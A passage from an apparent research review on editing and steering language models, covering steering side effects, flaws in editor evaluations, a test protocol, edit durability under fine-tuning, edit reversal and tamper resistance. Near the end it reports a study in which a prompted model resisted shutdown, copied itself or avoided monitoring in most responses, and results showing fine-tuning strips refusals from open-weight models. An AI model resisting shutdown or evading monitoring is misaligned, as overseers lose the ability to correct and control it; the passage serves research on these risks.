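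A language model graded how clearly each answer expressed the target concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers summarised side effects by giving equal weight to eleven measures, in areas such as fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation method beat prompting on the balance of effect and side effects for either model. Every activation method that made answers express the concept more strongly also had more side effects. Some of these methods had beaten prompting on an earlier benchmark, whose only side-effect measures were fluency and relevance to the instruction.

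The next table shows changes relative to the unsteered 2-billion-weight model, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The first number is for English prompts and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A-PSR learns a steering direction and adjusts its strength for each token. The last row shows results for the simple average-difference vector.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
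|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Average difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

A-PSR had the strongest effect, so steering is still useful to a developer who needs a stronger effect than prompting can provide. The average-difference vector was as effective in other languages as in English but did about twice as much damage, which an English-only test would not have shown.

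Methods rank differently on individual measures, so the overall ranking depends on how much each side effect matters to the developer. Yang and colleagues also used ordinary models, so their results compare editors rather than ways of training. Running the suite on a model before and after KL-then-steer would show whether that training reduces side effects at every steering strength or only at some.

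### Forecasting which side effects to check

Nobody can test for every side effect, and researchers usually choose a few by hand. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, published in August 2026, measured side effects systematically across 67 behaviours in three models. It steered each behaviour that responded reliably (47 to 52 of them, depending on the model) at five strengths. A separate language model then scored about 128,000 answers from each of the three models on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4.

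Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random steering directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. Side effects depended on which behaviour in a pair was the target. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

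Developers often try to predict side effects from the cosine similarity of two steering vectors. That can't work for such pairs, because the similarity is the same whichever behaviour the developer steers. Cosine measures explained at most 23% of the variation. The paper's own forecast treats the two behaviours differently:

forecast effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, and rⱼ is a linear probe that detects behaviour j a few layers later. The matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear at the probe's layer. Fitting W and the probes takes about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers and no steering.

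For behaviours left out of the fitting, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecast predicted the size of an effect less accurately than a simple average of how much each behaviour had changed under other steering vectors. It can help a researcher decide what to check, but it can't replace checking because it got at least one in five directions wrong.

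The full set of measurements could also compare two ways of training. If preparation works, steering should still change the target behaviour but affect fewer of the other 66.

### Failures that simple scores hide

The scoring method alone can change which editor looks best. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) scored four editors on CounterFact in three ways. On GPT-J, MEMIT came first when an edit only had to make the new answer more probable than the old one. It came third when the model had to write the answer, and last when each token of the answer had to be the model's top choice.

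Searching the generated text for the right answer can count a match that doesn't answer the question. When a prompt asked where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, the model's answer counted as correct because it later mentioned that he was born in Rome. Pooling scores across different kinds of questions can also make an unedited model look better than an edited one. RippleEdits mixes questions about an edit's consequences with questions about knowledge that should stay the same, and GPT-J scored higher on it unedited (54.3%) than after editing with any of the four editors.

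An editor can also get a respectable average score when its edits work for only one wording. In results from *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025), an editor called GRACE averaged 67.3% on CounterFact. It scored 99.6% for success and 98.6% for locality, but only 3.8% for generality, compared with 3.4% before any edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a similar problem with constrained fine-tuning, which learned the exact wording of the edits almost perfectly but generalised poorly to rewordings.

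The same text can be split into tokens in many ways. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that edits which hold under the standard tokenisation often fail under others.

A fixed list of questions can also miss side effects. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for them by adding random noise to the input vectors of a prompt about an edited fact, then comparing the model's final activations before and after the edit. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.6% of CounterFact edits, but the average similarity between the activations was only 0.68, where 1 would mean no change. The edit therefore affects many nearby inputs, but the similarity score doesn't measure how many of those changes are harmful. Some of the noisy prompts may still express the edited fact, in which case the answer should change.

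Edits that work one at a time can also fail when made in sequence. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that small unwanted changes add up and that later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones. *ManiEdit* (2026) made 500 edits in a row to a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and tested the edited model on judging sentiment, grammar and paraphrases. Accuracy on all three tasks was near zero after 100 edits with two of the comparison editors, and by 500 edits with a third. Guessing would score about 50% on these two-option tasks, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers. The paper's own editor kept accuracy within about 1% of the original.

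### A test protocol

These requirements suggest the following test of whether a training method makes a network more editable:

1. **Train** at least three networks with each method, from different random seeds, using the same data, labels and computation. Report their accuracy and cost before any edit.
2. **Write about 100 requests** on facts or concepts that every network knows but hasn't practised editing. Add some on practised concepts to see how far the gain carries over.
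3. **Use two different editors**, including one that the training didn't anticipate. Give each the same tuning budget and number of attempts on every network, hide how the network was trained, and randomise the order.
4. **Make each edit on a fresh copy.** Where the editor has an adjustable strength, vary it and compare success at equal levels of side effects.
5. **Score written answers** to the request, rewordings, negations and questions that depend on the edited fact. Repeat some with other tokenisations. Then check related facts, unrelated facts, general ability and refusals.
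6. **Make all the edits in sequence** on another copy. After 1, 10 and 100 edits, test general ability and every edit made so far.
7. **For removals**, add a network that never trained on the removed data, and give every network the same relearning test.

The results should include all four combinations of training and editor, along with the interaction and its margin of error.

The figure of 100 requests comes from a rough calculation. Ropinski and Kranz found that net scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.17 between edits on the same network. If the errors are independent, the difference between two networks on one request has a standard deviation of 0.17 × √2 ≈ 0.24. The interaction combines four scores, so its standard deviation is 0.17 × 2 = 0.34. The number of requests needed to detect an effect of 0.10 four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

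n ≈ (2.8 × standard deviation / 0.10)²

This gives 45 requests for the training gain and 91 for the interaction. The test would need more requests if the gain varied a lot from one to another. Language models may also vary more between training seeds than these image classifiers did.

Existing studies already meet many of the requirements separately:

| Requirement | Where it has been done | What is missing |
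|---|---|---|
| Training methods crossed with editors | Ropinski and Kranz; the dropout experiments | A test of the interaction |
| Unpractised concepts, equal budgets, hidden training | Ropinski and Kranz | Language models |
| Known links between facts | Behemoth; Niu's memory experiments | Natural text |
| Side effects across many strengths | Yang and colleagues | Models trained for steering |
| Known location of the facts | Boglioni and colleagues | The same edits on a model trained without masks |
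| Comparison with a model that never saw the data, and relearning | GRAM; NULLs | A second editor on the same models |
| Long sequences of edits | EngramEdit; *ManiEdit* | A second way of training |

A first combined test could take little compute, because Behemoth's invented facts fit in models with 31 million weights. A researcher could train several such models, some with rehearsed edits and some without, and then edit them all with both ROME and LoRA. Testing the linked facts would also show whether rehearsal improves propagation.

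## Whether edits last, and who can make them

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, and this can overwrite the edit. They may also need to undo an edit that turns out to be wrong. If the weights are public, anyone can edit the model.

### Fine-tuning after an edit

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well edited facts and facts learned in pretraining survive fine-tuning. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and chose 100 others that the model had already learned well. The editing methods were ROME, MEMIT, plain fine-tuning of one layer, and MALMEN, a learned editor in the same family as MEND. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, short factual statements, film-review classification or instruction following. They removed any training text that shared key words with the facts, so that fine-tuning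 would not contradict them.

Editing alone reduced recall of the untouched facts from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning hardly changed it after that. Edited facts generally did worse. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT survived least well on three of the four tasks, but ROME's survived best after training on factual statements, which resemble the prompts used for editing. MALMEN's edits survived about as well as pretrained facts, except after training on factual statements.

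In one example, ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and the model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. Fine-tuning for 1.2 passes through the web text reduced this to 4.9% but did not restore the original fact. The top answer was now "Intel", and "Microsoft" was not among the top three.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table shows success rates for 100 ZsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

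| Editor and model | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Full fine-tuning damaged edits the most on average, but it removed most of them in Llama 2 and almost none in GPT-J. Larger batches of edits usually survived less well. With 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the edits' success rate from 96.6% to 66.5%. Edits to rare words, such as the name of an order of lichens, seemed more likely to disappear than edits to common words such as "English".

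The table has no matching group of pretrained facts, so some of these losses may reflect a general change in how the models answer questions. Wen and Zhang's comparison suggests that such a change doesn't account for all of them.

### Which layers matter

Wen and Zhang protected edits by freezing the layers around them. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, they edited an early layer and then fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th. The edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones. Fine-tuning five neighbouring layers at a time damaged the edits most when the five were centred on the edited layer. With layers frozen, however, the model needs more training to learn the new task, and freezing becomes impractical once most layers contain edits.

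Cheng and colleagues tested 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 and reached a different conclusion. They report success rates of 57.8% after fine-tuning only the edited layers, 60.3% after fine-tuning only the others, and 90.55% after fine-tuning all of them. The last figure is probably a mistake, because it is identical to the paper's main result for GPT-2 XL, and it would be surprising if training every layer did the least harm to the edits. The main results for Llama 2 range from 48.6% to 56.9% after fine-tuning all layers, so the choice of layers may have made little difference.

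Even so, freezing the edited layers didn't protect these edits well. An edit changes a weight matrix W so that it maps a key k to a new value. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer, the same subject may produce a different key, k′, and Wk′ may no longer give the new answer. Wen and Zhang's best results came from fine-tuning only the layers after the edit, which leaves k unchanged.

### Why edits are more fragile than pretrained facts

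Wen and Zhang suggest that an edited fact is stored in one layer, while pretraining spreads a fact across several. This would explain why the choice of layers to fine-tune affected edited facts much more than pretrained ones. The models gave edited answers a probability of over 99%, compared with about 60% for pretrained answers, so low confidence in the edited facts can't explain the difference.

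They also point out that a model learns a pretrained fact from many different sentences, while an editor often uses only one. Their experiments don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of location. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that teaching a model new facts through varied examples preserved more of its earlier knowledge. This supports using varied wording, but it doesn't show whether the new facts themselves last longer.

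*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes forgetting to overlap between keys, the same overlap that makes ROME's edits spill over to other subjects. A new fact doesn't affect an older one if their keys don't overlap, even if the older fact is stored in only a few places. In the paper's experiments, teaching a model up to a million facts about subjects named with random identifiers caused only 0 to 4 percentage points of forgetting. When the names had ordinary meanings, they overlapped more with real subjects, and forgetting rose sharply with the number of new facts.

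### Whether concentrating a fact would help

Nobody seems to have tested whether edits last longer in a network trained to concentrate each concept in a few units or one direction. Ropinski and Kranz try to concentrate concepts this way with Edit-Ready Training, but they don't report fine-tuning the network after editing it, and they leave sequences of edits to future work.

Edits to prepared networks may be less durable than edits to ordinary ones. If a fact is concentrated in one place and later training disrupts it, the network has no copy elsewhere. Prepared networks also need smaller edits, and Cheng and colleagues found that the edits erased by fine-tuning had shifted activations less than those that survived. Strong weight decay might also make edits less durable if it makes a network easier to retrain.

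However, a developer who knows where a fact is stored can freeze a few units instead of most of the network. Training could also keep the fact's key away from the keys that other topics use. Concentrating a fact in a few units therefore seems likely to help only if later training doesn't change those units or the activations that reach them. A direct test would make the same edits in prepared and standard networks, fine-tune both to the same accuracy on a new task, and compare how many edits survive with and without freezing.

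Such a test should measure survival several times during fine-tuning. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of facts and then fine-tuned it only on new facts. Recall of one old set collapsed, recovered, and then slowly declined. The model never saw those facts again during fine-tuning, so they must have survived the collapse in a hidden form. Wen and Zhang saw no such recovery in their ROME edits, whose average probability fell quickly and then levelled off.

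### Undoing one edit and keeping the others

An operator may discover that one edit out of a hundred was mistaken or malicious. If the edits are separate memory entries, as in EngramEdit, the operator can switch that one off. If they are weight changes, a developer who kept the original model and a record of the edits can reapply the others to the original. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case where only the edited model remains.

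Their method relies on writing the edited matrix as a sum of components, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where σᵢ is the strength of each. Earlier work found that edits lie mainly in the strongest components, so deleting these removes all the edits together. To remove only some edits, Jiang and colleagues change individual entries within these components:

1. Make a copy of the model without the strongest components. It serves as a rough substitute for the original model.
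2. In the edited model, multiply each entry of the strongest uᵢ and vᵢ by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1. Then rescale each vector to its old length.
3. Train the gates until the model's next-token predictions for the unwanted edits match the copy's. A penalty limits changes at tokens other than the last token of the subject.
4. Rebuild the matrix from the adjusted components.

They made 100 edits and then undid 50. For comparison, they used AlphaEdit to edit those 50 facts back towards the copy's predictions. In the results for Llama-3-8B below, "undone" is how often the next token for an unwanted edit matches the original model's, and "kept" is how often the next token for another edit matches the edited model's.

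| Test set and first editor | Gates: undone / kept | Editing back: undone / kept |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, ROME | 76% / 84% | 76% / 91% |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 50% / 57% | 51% / 79% |
| ZsRE, ROME | 73% / 87% | 61% / 86% |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 41% / 49% | 40% / 46% |

Both methods worked much better on ROME's edits, which change a single layer, than on AlphaEdit's, which change several. Concentrating an edit in one layer may therefore make it easier to undo, even if it also makes the edit easier to lose.

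The gates had no consistent advantage on Llama-3-8B. They did better on ZsRE with GPT-2 XL, where they kept 77% of the other ROME edits and editing back kept 47%. When only one fact had to be undone, editing it back usually disturbed the others less.

The copy limits what either method can achieve. For AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B, the copy matched the original model only 51% of the time. The operator also has to know which facts to undo, and Jiang and colleagues don't test what happens when a detector gets some of them wrong.

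### The conflict with tamper resistance

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) uses "steerability" to cover any way of changing a model's behaviour, including prompts and fine-tuning, and distinguishes two kinds. *Authorised steerability* is how reliably a model's builders and users can produce the behaviour they intend. *Unauthorised steerability* is how reliably attackers can produce behaviour that the builders have disallowed. Safety requires high authorised steerability, and security requires low unauthorised steerability. When a model's weights are public, anyone can use the same techniques.

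Hoscilowicz used 76 scenarios that give a model reasons to resist shutdown, copy itself or avoid monitoring. A 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model showed such behaviour in 81.7% of responses when a short added instruction encouraged it, and in 2.8% when an instruction discouraged it. The same simple intervention can therefore encourage or discourage the behaviour, but the experiment didn't involve weight edits.

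Edit-Ready Training provides more direct evidence, because it helped editing methods that used no information about how the networks were prepared. So it would presumably help anyone who has the weights edit them, at least for image classifiers like these.

A developer also can't recall weights after publishing them, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance*. If the developer later corrects the model, the correction doesn't reach existing copies, and the owners of those copies can still change them.

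Training a model to resist modification hasn't solved this problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. Modification could greatly weaken every model's refusals while largely preserving its general ability. Better defences might also hinder the developer. Hoscilowicz describes a proposal to make a model lose much of its general ability when someone fine-tunes it, which would also hamper authorised fine-tuning.

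### Ways to reconcile the two aims

A developer can put a capability in a removable module, publish the model without that module, and keep the complete version for trusted users. GRAM resisted relearning almost as well as data filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues argue for building protection into open-weight models by filtering the pretraining data.

This resolves the conflict for capabilities that the public model doesn't need. It doesn't help with behaviour that has to stay in the model, such as refusing harmful requests, and it can't stop others from training the model on their own data. *TamperBench* tested refusals, so its results don't show that removing knowledge would fail too.

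Another approach publishes the capability in a locked form. In El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, a secret key lists pairs of attention heads and neurons to swap between layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. The model has to learn from the start to work in both arrangements:

1. During pretraining, run the model on public text in both arrangements. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public one learns to depend less on them.
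2. Freeze all the other weights, and train the swappable ones on private data in the keyed arrangement. A penalty keeps the public model's predictions close to what they were.

A model with 180 million weights recalled all 400 invented facts from its private training data with the key, and none without it. A model with 650 million weights learned Spanish in the keyed arrangement, but its Spanish didn't improve in the public one. The method can add as little as about 5% to pretraining compute. El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock resists attempts to extract the private capability by fine-tuning and still holds if part of the key leaks. But the capability remains in the published weights, so if the whole key leaked, the developer couldn't withdraw access. The lock also doesn't prevent people from modifying the public model.

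*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) controls updates more directly by having authorised fine-tuning change only one part of the model, the key. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of full fine-tuning with the key, but was close to random without it, at 1.02% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The method would suit a company that sells access to a model, but not one that wants the public to have a useful version.

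According to Hoscilowicz, the only widely used solution is to keep the weights private and let people use the model through the developer's servers. The developer can then edit the model, undo edits and update every user's version at once. Attackers can still try to manipulate the model through prompts, and outside researchers cannot inspect or adapt the weights.
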